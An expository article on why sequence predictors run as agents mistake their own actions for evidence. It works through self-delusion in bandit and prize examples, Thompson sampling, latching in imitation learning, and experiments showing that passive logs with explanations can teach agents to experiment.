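# Limits of passively trained predictors when deployed as agents

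## Predicting a log and acting on the world

A passively trained predictor is a machine-learning model that has learned to continue recorded sequences without influencing what the records contain. Large language models start out this way, by learning to predict the next word in text that people wrote. Engineers can turn such a model into an agent by having it predict what a capable person would do next and then carrying out the predicted action. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) give the example of chess, where a model that predicts a grandmaster's moves can also supply moves in a new game. They add that in most cases the resulting agent is less capable than the experts it predicts, and that some of the shortfall would remain even if the predictions were as good as the data allow.

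The shortfall matters most for interactive resources, such as search engines, code interpreters and laboratory experiments, which are useful only to an agent that acts on them and reads the result. Can a model learn to use these resources from records alone?

Suppose a company has kept thousands of records of one office task. In each record, a manager asks for a correction to the current staff handbook, and an employee immediately opens the right one of ten similarly named versions and makes the change. Each version was the current one in a tenth of the records. These records form a log, which is a fixed record of someone else's observations and actions that the learner cannot add to. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes another way to produce a log, in which a person steers a robot by keyboard or joystick while a computer stores each state and action.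 *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) reserves the word "expert" for proficient agents, but here it means whoever produced the actions, well or badly, because much of the text that language models learn from was written by people who were not proficient at anything in particular.

The employees knew which version was current because they had heard it at a meeting that the log does not record. Facts that the expert used and the log omits are hidden information. Suppose a model trained on this log receives the same request. It has no access to the meeting, but it could find the current version with one call to its search tool. If it reproduces the log faithfully, it will not search, because nobody in the log did. It will treat the ten versions as equally likely, open one, and be wrong nine times in ten. It will then edit that file, because the employees in the log always edited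 the file they opened. It is unclear whether real models behave this way or have learned from other records to search when they lack the answer.

### From prediction to action

A predictor can be made to act by running it in a loop. The model takes the history so far as input and outputs a probability for every possible next action. A surrounding program samples one action from this distribution and carries it out. The environment, which may be a file system, a website or a person at a keyboard, returns a reply. The program appends the action and the reply to the history, and the loop repeats. The model's parameters don't change during this process, so information gained during a task can affect later actions only through the history.

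The rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation is the agent's policy. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, write the policy of an agent built this way as

P(aₜ₊₁ | a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ)

where each a is an action and each o an observation. An onlooker who merely wants to forecast the expert uses exactly the same expression. For the onlooker, though, the past actions in it are the expert's, whereas for the agent they are its own earlier samples. Nothing in the notation marks the difference, and the text need not mark it either, as one pass through the handbook task shows.

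| Text in the sequence | Who produced it in the log | Who produced it in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the leave allowance in the current handbook | A manager | A user |
| open handbook_4 | An employee who knew that version 4 was current | The model |
| (contents of handbook_4) | The file system | The file system |
| replace "20 days" with "25 days" | The same employee | The model |
| File saved | The file system | The file system |

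The two sequences can match word for word. Only the commands have a new author, and that author had not been at the meeting.

In ordinary pretraining, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) applies the same formula to every row of the table, summing −log p(token | all earlier tokens) over every token (a word or a piece of one). A token in a command therefore adds as much to the loss as a token in a file's contents that the model found equally improbable. Ortega and colleagues note that a sequence predictor of this kind handles actions and observations uniformly, as symbols.

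### What later training adds

When developers fine-tune a language model on recorded agent sessions, they usually apply the loss only to the action tokens, so the model sees the environment's replies as context but isn't trained to predict them. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) tested this convention in *Don't Mask the Environment*, using Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 50,000 recorded terminal sessions, once with the loss on actions alone and once with the loss on replies as well. After fine-tuning, the two versions of the smaller model solved 4.5% and 4.4% of tasks in a single attempt on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. But training on actions alone had made the model worse at predicting the terminal's replies than it was before fine-tuning, and after identical reinforcement learning it solved 5.6% of tasks, against 7.2%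 for the version also trained on replies. With the larger model, the action-only version stayed ahead on single attempts, 12.3% to 11.0%, and fell behind only when each task allowed several attempts.

The choice of loss affects what a model retains about the consequences of actions, but it does not determine who chose those actions. Chat formats mark which passages belong to the assistant, but in supervised fine-tuning an expert wrote those passages too, so the model has never been trained on a history of its own actions.

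Fine-tuning of this kind is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy π to predict the expert's actions from the log by minimising −Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ) over the recorded pairs of situation sᵢ and action aᵢ. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes two weaknesses of this method. First, a cloned policy never matches the expert exactly, so it drifts into situations that the log does not contain, where its errors compound. This difference between the situations in the log and those the deployed agent encounters is called distribution shift. Second, the log records only the consequences of the expert's actions. For example, an agent that learns to book flights from successful bookings has never seen the error message that follows an invalid date.

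The agent's failure in the handbook case is a different problem from distribution shift. The agent starts from a situation that the log covers thousands of times, with the same request and the same ten files, and it still opens the wrong one. More records of the same kind would make its one-in-ten estimate more precise, but it would open the wrong file just as often.

On-policy training, or training on sequences the learner itself produced, addresses both problems, and reinforcement learning is its most common form. The model attempts a task, a reward measures the result, and training makes the rewarded actions more probable. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most language agents still relied on supervised fine-tuning with expert data. Most language-model agents deployed in 2026 also receive reinforcement learning, which *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) describes as a key method for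 improving both reasoning and interactive decisions. In this training, developers have to distinguish the model's tokens from the environment's. *Selective Rollout* (2026) computes the loss only on the model's tokens and reports that including the environment's tokens destabilises training. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the same rule, explaining that training would otherwise reinforce text the model did not generate.

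The question about passive predictors therefore concerns what prediction alone provides, not the typical commercial agent. It still matters in practice because reinforcement learning usually starts from a predictor, and reward can strengthen searching only if the model already searches occasionally.

### Seeing and doing

A falling barometer predicts rain, but pushing the needle down does not cause rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) uses a version of this example, which goes back to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, to distinguish correlation from causation. A drop in air pressure causes both the lower reading and the storm. Air pressure is a confounder, a variable that influences both an action (here, a reading) and its outcome, so that the two correlate beyond any effect one has on the other.

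Some invented numbers make the difference exact. Suppose that pressure is low on 20 days in 100, that storms follow on 16 of those days and on 4 of the other 80, and that the needle falls exactly when the pressure does. Anyone who sees the needle fall should expect a storm with probability 16/20, or 80%. Anyone who pushes it down on a day picked at random should expect one with probability

0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.20

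which is simply the ordinary rate of storms. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes the first quantity as P(storm | low) and the second as P(storm | do(low)). The notation do(a) stands for an intervention, which sets an action from outside so that it carries no evidence about its usual causes. In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, an intervention on the needle deletes the arrow that runs from the air pressure to the needle and leaves every other arrow in place.

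Experimenters rely on the same idea when they randomise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes someone who sets a barometer dial using a randomising device. The correlation between the dial and storms then disappears, which shows that the dial did not cause them. If the correlation had persisted, it would have been evidence of a real effect. An experiment therefore requires interaction, and it is informative because the experimenter chooses the action without regard to its usual causes.

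In the handbook log, the identity of the current version corresponds to the air pressure. It determined both which file the employee opened and whether the edit landed in the right place. When an employee opens version 4, it is current with probability 1, but when the agent opens version 4 without knowing which version is current, the probability is still one in ten. A predictor that has learned only the first figure will apply it to the second case. This error is central to Ortega and colleagues' formal account.

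Pushing a barometer's needle does nothing to the weather, but an agent's actions can return evidence about the world. Opening a file returns its contents, and running a search returns an answer. Ortega and colleagues state that an agent cannot learn about the world from its own choice of action, only from the effects of that action. They also show that this problem disappears if the agent can see everything the expert relied on, because observing an action and taking it then lead to the same prediction. If the minutes of the meeting had been in every record and in the deployed agent's history, copying the employees would have been enough.

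### Three positions

Ortega and colleagues argue that a predictor run as an agent will generally treat its own actions as evidence of what an expert would have known, an error they call self-delusion. More data of the same kind cannot remove the error, because the log omits the facts that explain the expert's choices.

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue that when a log includes experts' experiments and their results, a model can learn from them how to experiment. If the model can act once deployed, it can then discover causal relations that do not appear in its training data.

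The remaining view is that no log covers what a capable agent will do, because a log records outcomes only for the actions its experts took and gives little evidence about the value of other actions. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) therefore expect superhuman capabilities to come mostly from agents' own experience.

Silver and Sutton also said that progress from supervised learning on human data alone is "demonstrably slowing", according to VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web*. Crouse (2025), in *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, quotes a similar remark about mathematics, coding and science. This claim is separate from the argument about coverage, because a log could keep yielding improvements for years and still contain nothing about actions that nobody in it took.

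Each of the first two camps concedes part of the other's case. Lampinen and colleagues state that confounding remains a challenge for passive learners, and they expect models with some active training to be more robust. Ortega and colleagues accept that self-delusion does little harm where the observations reveal most of what the expert knew. Much of the disagreement is about what realistic logs contain, especially how often they include the expert's reasons and how often they show someone without the answer looking for it. The camps also differ on how far a learned habit of investigation carries over to unfamiliar problems, and on whether the remedy for any remaining gap is better records, explicit assumptions about the hidden causes, or new interaction with the world.

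Suppose the handbook log is changed so that one record in five comes from a new employee who missed the meeting and searched before opening anything. A model that matches this log will search in one run out of five, although in all five it lacks the information about which file is current. In the other four runs it will open a file straight away, which in this log only people who already knew the current file did. A prompt that identifies the writer as a newcomer would increase the share of runs in which the model searches, perhaps to all of them.

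## The view that predictors mistake their own actions for evidence

If a model trained on the handbook log with newcomers picks a file at random and opens it straight away, it will predict that the file is the current one, as it was for the employees who opened a file straight away. Ortega and colleagues start with a problem that has only two choices and trace this error to a single factor in a probability formula.

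### The prize and the frog

One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert who knows the arrangement always opens the box with the prize. The log records which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not the arrangement (θ in the formulas below). Half of the records therefore read "box 1, prize" and the other half "box 2, prize".

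A model that only watches the expert predicts as well as anyone could. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert has opened box 1, the prize must be in box 1, so the model is right to set

P(prize | a = 1) = 1

Now suppose the model has to choose for itself. It samples a box from the same distribution, and box 1 comes up. The program adds this choice to the history and asks for the next prediction, and the model again gives the prize a probability of 1. It would have done the same for box 2. The right answer is 1/2 in both cases, because a random draw has no connection with the position of the prize. Treating the choice as an intervention gives that answer:

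P(prize | do(a = 1)) = P(θ = 1) × 1 + P(θ = 2) × 0 = 1/2

Opening the box brings in new evidence, and the same error affects how the model uses it. If o stands for what the agent finds, the probability of each arrangement afterwards is

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a) if the expert chose the box

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a) if the agent chose it

where ∝ means that the results still need scaling so that they add up to 1. The formulas differ only in the factor P(a | θ), which is the probability that an expert would choose a if the arrangement were θ. An expert's choice is informative because it depends on θ. The agent's choice does not depend on θ, so the factor has no place in the second formula. The action still appears in P(o | θ, a), because the agent can interpret a frog only if it knows which box it opened.

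If the agent opens box 1 and finds the frog, the second formula gives probability 1 that the prize is in box 2. Because no expert ever found a frog, the first formula gives zero for both arrangements and therefore no answer. A neural network would still output some prediction, but the log would not determine it.

The argument predates large language models. *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (Ortega and Braun, 2009) describes a statistician who fits a model to data and then uses it to generate artificial data. She would never feed the artificial data back into the model as evidence. She then learns that the source of the real data produces new values only after receiving her simulated ones. The new values are real evidence, and she needs to know what she sent to interpret them, but the values she sent are still not evidence about the source.

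### One pull of a five-armed bandit

An agent that acts repeatedly receives evidence after every action, which could in principle correct the error. Ortega and colleagues examine this case with a five-armed bandit, a slot machine with five levers, or arms. Each arm is equally likely to be the best one. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and every other arm with probability 0.25. The expert knows which arm is best but pulls it with probability only 0.6, and pulls each of the others with probability 0.1. The agent doesn't know which arm is best, but it sees whether each pull pays out.

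Suppose the agent's first pull happens to be arm 3, and it pays nothing.

| | If arm 3 is best | If one particular other arm is best |
|---|---|---|
| Probability beforehand | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Probability that the expert would pull arm 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Probability that arm 3 pays nothing | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Product of all three (conditioning) | 0.030 | 0.015 |
| Product without the expert's row (intervening) | 0.05 | 0.15 |

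There are four other arms, so conditioning on the action gives arm 3 a probability of 0.030 / (0.030 + 4 × 0.015), or 0.33. Treating the action as an intervention gives 0.05 / (0.05 + 4 × 0.15), or 0.08. Both agents started at 0.20 and saw arm 3 fail, but the agent that conditions on its action is now more confident in arm 3.

An expert is six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it is the best arm (0.6 against 0.1), so the pull multiplies by 6 the odds that arm 3 is the best rather than any other arm. The failure is three times as likely if arm 3 is not the best (0.75 against 0.25), so it divides those odds by 3, and the two together double them.

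These doublings accumulate. If the agent pulls arm 3 ten times and fails every time, the odds favouring arm 3 over any other arm reach 2¹⁰ to 1, and the agent gives arm 3 a probability of 99.6%. The effect on behaviour starts with the first failure, after which the agent that conditions pulls arm 3 again with probability 0.27 and the agent that intervenes does so with probability 0.14.

Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty pulls for each policy, with the arms labeled so that arm 1 is best. In one conditioning run, the agent found arm 1 and stayed with it. In another, it pulled arm 3 nineteen times and collected five rewards. In the third, it settled on arm 2; it tried arm 1 once and received a reward, then went back to arm 2 for the next nine pulls. In each intervening run, the agent tried at least four arms. Over the last five pulls of all three runs, it chose arm 1 fourteen times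 out of fifteen.

The printed runs are more repetitive than expected under the stated model. In that model, even an agent that is certain about arm 3 copies the expert's erratic behaviour and pulls that arm with probability 0.6, so the eighteen consecutive pulls of arm 3 in one run should happen about once in 10,000 attempts. The expert behind these runs was probably less erratic than described. Three runs per policy are weak evidence in any case, and the later experiments described below are a better guide to how often the error persists.

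### Thompson sampling

The corrected policy draws its next action from

P(aₜ₊₁ | do(a₁, …, aₜ), o₁, …, oₜ) = Σ P(aₜ₊₁ | θ) × P(θ | do(a₁, …, aₜ), o₁, …, oₜ)

where the sum runs over all values of θ. There is a simple way to draw from such a sum. The agent picks one value of θ at random, according to the current probabilities, and then does what an expert who knew that value would do. In the bandit, it picks an arm that might be the best one, acts for one round as if it were, and updates on the reward.

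This procedure is Thompson sampling. Ortega and Braun (2013), in *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference*, trace it to a 1933 paper on drug trials. Thompson wanted to find out which of two drugs was better while giving the worse one to as few patients as possible. If the first drug had a 70% chance of being better, given the evidence so far, Thompson proposed giving it to 70% of the next patients and the other to the remaining 30%. A good drug that did badly at first by chance would then stay in the trial.

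Ortega and Braun derived Thompson sampling, which most researchers had treated as a rule of thumb, from a problem about imitation. A designer has one suitable expert for each possible environment, doesn't know which environment the agent will face, and wants the single agent that will stay closest, on average, to the right expert. That agent is the ordinary sequence predictor if past actions count as ordinary data, but Thompson sampling if they count as interventions. Ortega and Braun call the second solution the Bayesian control rule.

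The two agents were compared in a simulation with two possible environments. In each, the right expert produced a favoured symbol 90% of the time and the environment produced the same symbol only 60% of the time, so actions were much stronger clues than observations. The ordinary predictor settled on the wrong expert in some runs, while the corrected agent always settled on the right one.

Thompson sampling also performs reasonably well by the standards of reinforcement learning. Ortega and Braun (2008), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, tested it on ten-armed bandits in 1,000 runs of 1,000 pulls each. It eventually performed about as well as Gittins indices, which take hours to compute in advance, though Gittins indices did much better in the early pulls. A simple strategy that usually pulls the arm with the best record so far got stuck and pulled the best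 arm only about 60% of the time.

The Gittins method's early lead matters for interactive resources. As Ortega and Braun note, that method deliberately takes actions to gain information, while their rule only samples from what the experts would do. In a bandit this difference does little harm, because every pull also tests the arm. It does more harm in the handbook case, because nobody in the original log searched. Whatever value of θ the corrected agent samples, the matching expert opens a file. The agent will correctly give that file a one-in-ten chance of being current, but it still won't search. Correcting self-delusion therefore gives an agent accurate beliefs about what it doesn't know, but it doesn't lead the agent to take actions that no expert took.

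Ortega and Braun prove that the corrected agent ends up behaving like the right expert, but they assume a finite set of candidate environments that includes the true one. They also assume that if two environments look the same while the agent follows the right expert's policy, their experts behave the same way. Without the second assumption, the agent might never collect the evidence that would tell the two environments apart.

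### Latching

Engineers who trained driving systems by imitation had noticed something similar before anyone explained it this way. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, cite reports going back to 2006 of systems that repeated their last steering, braking or acceleration command. They call this latching and attribute it to a policy treating its own past actions as the expert's. The driving reports don't establish this explanation by themselves, because an imitator can also learn to copy the previous action even when nothing is hidden from it.

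Swamy and colleagues tested the explanation on a version of the five-armed bandit with two adjustable sources of noise. The expert pulls a wrong arm with probability ε_exp. After each pull, the agent sees a plus or a minus indicating whether the arm was right, and this feedback is wrong with probability ε_obs. For many combinations of the two settings, they ran 100 trials of 2,000 pulls with two agents. Both agents computed their probabilities exactly and differed only in whether they included the factor P(a | θ) for their own actions.

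The agent that left the factor out matched the expert in every setting where the feedback carried any information. The agent that included it succeeded in some regions of settings and failed in others, and the boundaries were so abrupt that a slight change in either kind of noise could turn success into failure or failure into success. Where it failed, it chose its first arm at random and kept pulling it, so even after 2,000 rounds of feedback it was right in one episode out of five, the same rate as chance.

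The odds calculation explains why the boundaries are so sharp. Suppose the agent keeps pulling one wrong arm. Each pull multiplies the odds in favour of that arm by

A = (1 − ε_exp) / (ε_exp / 4)

Each minus divides the odds by B = (1 − ε_obs) / ε_obs, and each plus multiplies them by B. Because the arm is wrong, a fraction 1 − ε_obs of the pulls give a minus and the rest give a plus. With the same expert as before (ε_exp = 0.4), A is 6, and 100 pulls have roughly the following effect.

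| Feedback wrong | Effect of the agent's own actions on the odds | Effect of the feedback | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% of the time | × 10⁷⁸ | ÷ 10⁸⁹ | ÷ 10¹¹ |
| 12% of the time | × 10⁷⁸ | ÷ 10⁶⁶ | × 10¹² |

At 8% the agent abandons the wrong arm, and at 12% it becomes practically certain that the wrong arm is the right one. The switch happens where ln A = (1 − 2ε_obs) × ln B. On either side of that point, even a small average change per pull compounds over 2,000 pulls, so the agent rarely ends up undecided. In the actual experiment the agents also occasionally pulled other arms, which moves the switching point but doesn't remove it.

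The calculation also implies that a better expert makes the problem worse. As ε_exp falls, the expert's choices become stronger evidence and A grows. If the expert never errs, A is infinite, as in the prize-or-frog problem. Consistent with this, Swamy and colleagues found that the conditioning agent succeeded over a wider range of feedback noise when the expert made more mistakes. In *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022) varied both kinds of noise in the original bandit and found that an agent that conditions on its own actions matched the expert only where the expert was noisier than the environment.

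Bandits are artificial, so Swamy and colleagues also trained neural networks to control simulated robots. In one task, a two-legged robot had to run at a target speed that changed from one episode to the next. The expert saw the target, while the learner saw only whether the robot was running too fast or too slowly. In the other, a four-legged robot had to do the same, but the learner could see the target after the first 200 steps.

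In both tasks, a history of recent states and actions should have helped the learner work out the target. But with behaviour cloning, policies that received the last five states and the last four actions performed worse on average than policies that received only the current state. When the expert instead labelled the situations that the learner itself had reached, adding the history caused no sharp decline.

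Self-delusion would produce this pattern, but the experiment doesn't isolate it as the cause. The behaviour-cloning policies learned from only 25 recorded episodes, so part of the decline could come from overfitting. A policy with access to its previous actions could also have learned to copy them for other reasons.

### Why more data of the same kind does not help

Vuorio and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running memory of the sequence so far, to imitate the expert in the five-armed bandit. They ruled out the small log as an explanation by generating 100 new episodes for each of the 5,000 training steps instead of reusing a fixed log. They then compared the network with the exact formula that conditions on past actions.

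The network matched the formula closely, so it predicted the expert's sequences well. When it chose its own actions, it still followed the formula, and so it chose the best arm much less often than the expert did. The network had correctly learned that, in the training data, a pull of arm 3 is evidence that arm 3 is the best.

Training encourages this mistake because the loss measures how well the model predicts the expert's next action after a history that the expert produced. The expert's earlier pulls are clues to the best arm, so a model that ignored them would have a higher loss. A larger model or a longer log brings the predictor closer to the conditioning formula, and so to the full error. Ortega and colleagues conclude that neither a more expressive model nor more data removes the bias.

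They also argue that the problem would persist even if the log contained every possible sequence. The prize-or-frog log could have come from a different game, in which the expert picks a box at random and an assistant puts the prize behind it. The records would be identical, half "box 1, prize" and half "box 2, prize", but an agent that picked a box at random would always win, so P(prize | do(a)) would be 1 instead of 1/2. No learning method can tell the two games apart from the log alone. The learner needs an assumption about what caused the expert's choices, or some evidence from outside the log.

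Combining different records doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a training program lets the agent choose its first action and then looks for a record that continues from there. In the bandit, if the agent pulls arm 3 but the current record begins with arm 1, the program could switch to one that begins with arm 3. But that record probably comes from a machine on which arm 3 was the best, so the agent would again learn that its own choices tend to be right. Ortega and colleagues describe learning a corrected policy from a log alone as an open problem. Their remedy, counterfactual teaching, needs an expert during training to say what they would have done at each point the agent reaches.

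Vuorio and colleagues found the same failure in three simulated control tasks, again with an unlimited supply of expert episodes. In one, the controls for a spacecraft's left and right engines might be swapped, and only the expert knew whether they were. A network that imitated the expert without this information did much worse than an otherwise identical one that had it during training. The researchers had added noise to the environments so that the expert's actions were a more reliable clue than the environment's responses. Their results show that the error can persist with unlimited data under these conditions, but not how common these conditions are in ordinary logs.

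### Text as action

For a language model, the actions are the words it writes and the observations are the words that come from somewhere else. The hidden variable θ can be anything that the people who wrote the training text knew and the model cannot see, including their intentions and their mood. Ortega and colleagues work through a sequence of four words in which a user supplies the first and third words and the model supplies the second. To predict the fourth word, an ordinary language model computes

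P(θ | x₁, x₂, x₃) ∝ P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂) × P(x₂ | θ, x₁) × P(x₁ | θ) × P(θ)

The factor P(x₂ | θ, x₁) treats the model's own word as if someone who knew θ had chosen it. The corrected formula drops this factor and keeps the other three. The user's third word still counts as evidence, and the model still needs its own second word to interpret it, just as the agent with the boxes needs to know which box it opened.

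Douglas and colleagues give a more concrete example. Someone asks a model who wrote a research paper, and the model, which does not know, guesses "Maxwell". Its context now contains the statement that Maxwell is the author. In the training text, people who wrote such statements usually had some reason to, so the model continues as if the statement were true and may add further details about Maxwell.

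This case is harder in one respect than the bandit, which gives feedback after every pull. A model can write several paragraphs before anyone replies, and until then the only new text in its context is its own, with no feedback to offset it. Ortega and colleagues add that if such text enters the training data for later models, training on it will only reinforce the earlier errors.

Exposure bias is a more familiar explanation for errors in generated text. It is the distribution shift that occurs when a model trained on people's writing has to continue its own. Esanu argues in *Scrutinizing the foundations* that confounding explains what sort of errors result, while exposure bias doesn't. Exposure bias also grows as the text becomes less like the training data, whereas confounding can occur in ordinary text. "The author is Maxwell" is an ordinary sentence, and the error lies in what the model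 infers from it.

Esanu also expects fine-tuning on human feedback to reduce exposure bias without removing the confounding. Douglas and colleagues argue that further training on a model's own outputs can also remove self-delusion. Neither side settles the question with measurements on language models. Ortega and colleagues open their paper with an imaginary dialogue in which a fast-food assistant keeps returning to cheeseburgers after a customer has changed the order to tacos. Douglas and colleagues ran their experiments on small models that played simple games.

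### Where the effect fades

Ortega and colleagues accept that the error fades when the observations reveal θ. In the bandit example, the error shrinks as the payouts become more informative about which arm is best. If the best arm paid out 95% of the time and the others 5%, a failure would divide the odds that the pulled arm is best by 19, which outweighs the factor of 6 from the action. After one failed pull of arm 3, the agent that conditions on its own actions would lower its probability that arm 3 is best from 0.20 to 0.07. The correct figure would be 0.01, so the agent would still be too confident in arm 3, but it would soon switch to another arm.

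The outcome therefore depends on how informative the environment's responses are compared with the expert's choices. Vuorio and colleagues give the example of human drivers who hear a forecast of ice and slow down, even where they can't see the ice. A car trained on recordings of their driving, without the forecast, could treat its own high speed as a sign that the road is clear. A skid would be strong evidence of ice, but it would come too late. In the handbook task, if the nine outdated versions carry a note that they have been replaced, opening one reveals the mistake. If all ten files look alike, the reply "File saved" is the same whether or not the agent edited the right one.

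The correction assumes that the agent's choice has no connection with the hidden variable. Ortega and Braun call inference from one's own actions logically inconsistent, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) builds agents that do it on purpose. These agents form beliefs about a whole universe that includes themselves, and they update those beliefs on their own actions as well as on what they observe. They do this because other agents in the same universe may be forming beliefs about them. If another agent reasons in much the same way, one's own choice may be real evidence about what the other will choose. The assumption does hold in the handbook case, where a randomly sampled file number has no connection with what was said at the meeting.

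Self-delusion also disappears if the people who produced the bandit log didn't know which arm was best either, and chose each pull based only on the pulls and rewards already in the record. The probability of each action given the history is then the same for every value of θ, so the factor P(a | θ) cancels out of the first formula and leaves the second. A predictor trained on such a log can condition on its own actions without error, and it learns to continue sequences in which people find out which arm is best.

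## The view that passive data can teach a model to experiment

A log of people finding out which arm is best is a log of experiments, but a well-known argument by Judea Pearl seems to imply that a model could not learn about causes from it. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) sorts questions into three levels. The first, association, concerns what we can infer about one thing from observing another, such as a disease from a symptom. The second, intervention, concerns what will happen if someone acts, such as whether taking an aspirin will cure a headache. The third, counterfactuals, concerns what would have happened otherwise, such as whether the headache would have gone without the aspirin.

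Answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. For instance, a shop can't tell from its sales records what would happen if it doubled its price, because conditions may have been different when the price was previously high. Pearl concludes that a system fitted to observed data stays at the level of association, however much data it has and whatever objective it optimises.

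### Reading about an experiment

Lampinen and colleagues reply that passively received data can include the results of interventions. Someone who reads a scientific paper, for example, learns the results of experiments that other people ran.

Suppose a student pushes a barometer's needle down on randomly chosen days and records the weather each time. With the numbers used earlier, storms follow on about 20% of those days. A predictor trained on these records learns only an association, which is how often a storm follows a push. This still gives it the correct value of P(storm | do(low)), 0.20, because the student chose the days without regard to air pressure.

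Pearl has since accepted part of this reply. In an interview with Mackenzie (2023, *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*), he said that the restrictions no longer hold for models trained on text, because text can contain information about interventions and counterfactuals. He still held that ChatGPT had no causal model of its own and would not apply a solution to a new problem with the same structure. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) takes a position closer to his original one, arguing that prediction from data alone cannot go beyond association.

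However, a notebook about barometers doesn't help with an unfamiliar instrument. A model that could only repeat the results of experiments in its training data would be of little use where nobody had experimented yet. Lampinen and colleagues therefore make the stronger claim that a log can teach a model a method of experimenting that works on new systems.

### Experimenting first and pursuing the goal second

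Their argument concerns a system of n variables connected by cause and effect, with no loops. The agent sees the value of every variable and can set any of them. In each recorded episode, the expert faces a different system and acts in two phases:

do(X₁ = x₁), do(X₂ = x₂), …, do(Xₙ = xₙ), followed by the best actions for reaching a goal

The first phase is the same whatever the causal structure, so behaviour cloning can copy it as a fixed routine. Once the agent has carried out the routine on a new system, its history contains the effect of every variable. (If variables had joint effects, the routine would also need to set them in combination.) In the second phase, the expert's choices depend only on the goal and the results of the first phase, and the agent can see both.

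The argument shows that the information is available, but a network might still fail to use it on a structure it has never seen. Lampinen and colleagues tested this with five variables, A to E. Each episode had a new causal graph and new effect strengths. The agent had five steps to set variables to 4 or −4, and then had to make one named variable as high as possible. It learned by behaviour cloning from enough expert episodes that it never saw the same one twice.

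In the training episodes, D never influenced E, even indirectly. In the test episodes, D was on the strongest route to E, and in the harder version D itself was the best variable to set. The network had a separate input and a separate action for each variable, so nothing in its design encoded that D could behave like A or B. It still earned close to the maximum reward in both versions.

Simple rules of thumb could also earn much of that reward, so the researchers compared the agent's choices with those of four such rules. One repeated whichever experiment had produced the highest value of the goal variable. Another picked the experiment that had changed the goal variable most and reversed the experiment's sign if the change was downward. The other two used correlations among the observed values, and only one of them controlled for the other variables.

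An invented example shows how the first two rules go wrong. In this environment, when a variable's inputs add up to a negative number, its value is only a fifth of that sum. Suppose A and B influence C with strengths 1.5 and 0.5, with no noise.

| Action | Inputs to C | Value of C |
|---|---|---|
| Set A to −4 (tried) | −6 | −1.2 |
| Set B to 4 (tried) | 2 | 2 |
| Set A to 4 (not tried) | 6 | 6 |

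Both rules choose B, because it produced the higher value and the larger change. The best action is to set A to 4, but an agent can work this out only if it has learned how the environment shrinks negative values. The trained agent matched the expert's choices significantly more often than any of the four rules.

When the researchers replaced the experiments with passive observation in both training and testing, the agent earned much less. Pearl's restriction therefore still applies to each new graph, whose structure the agent cannot recover just by watching. The agent also generalised better when the training log was more varied. The main experiment allowed 1,277 graph structures in training. With 428, the agent generalised less well, and with 195 it generalised poorly, even though each structure could occur with infinitely many strengths.

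Real experimenters rarely have time to test everything, so a second version had ten variables, of which only five mattered in any episode. A cue marked those five, and the expert experimented only on them. Training excluded some sets of five. When tested on these sets, the agent intervened once on each marked variable and left the others alone. This shows that the routine can adapt to new combinations, but the agent didn't have to identify which variables were worth testing, the scientifically harder task, because the cue marked them.

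### What explanations add

Lampinen and colleagues then used a simulated room, which the agent saw as an image, with objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. In each episode, one of these features was secretly correct, and the agent earned a reward for picking up an object that was unique in that feature. In the first three trials, the agent had a magic wand that could change an object's features. If it gave one object a unique shape, picked it up and received a reward, then shape was the correct feature. In the final trial, it had no wand and had to choose among objects that were each unique in a different feature.

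The cloned agent did as well with new combinations of features as with familiar ones. It also coped with a harder arrangement of the objects, in which changing one object makes a different one unique. At most two of the three features had this arrangement in any training episode, but all three did in testing.

Here the agent also had to predict short explanations during training, such as a statement that shape was the correct feature and that the chosen object was the only square one. Agents that did not predict explanations learned and generalised much less well, even though they copied the same expert.

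Explanations also resolved an ambiguity that more of the same data could not. In a separate experiment without the wand, the rewarded object in every training episode was unique in colour, shape and texture, so the rewards did not show which feature mattered. Agents trained to predict explanations about shape later chose the object with the unique shape, and agents trained on explanations about texture or colour followed those features. The explanations supplied an assumption about causes that, according to Ortega and colleagues, a log of actions and outcomes cannot provide. However, the agents could not check this assumption and would have followed a wrong explanation just as readily.

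The last experiment used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict the next word. The researchers turned the wand game into text and put four complete games in the prompt. In these games the correct feature was always one of the same two, for instance colour or shape. The model then played a new game in which the third feature was correct. It chose which object to change and how, read the result, and then picked an object.

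Chinchilla generalised to the third feature only if the example games included explanations of the results or step-by-step reasoning. It then wrote the same kinds of text for itself in the new game. Either kind helped, and the model was most reliable with both. With both, it still did far better than chance when an unexpected fourth object appeared in the final choice.

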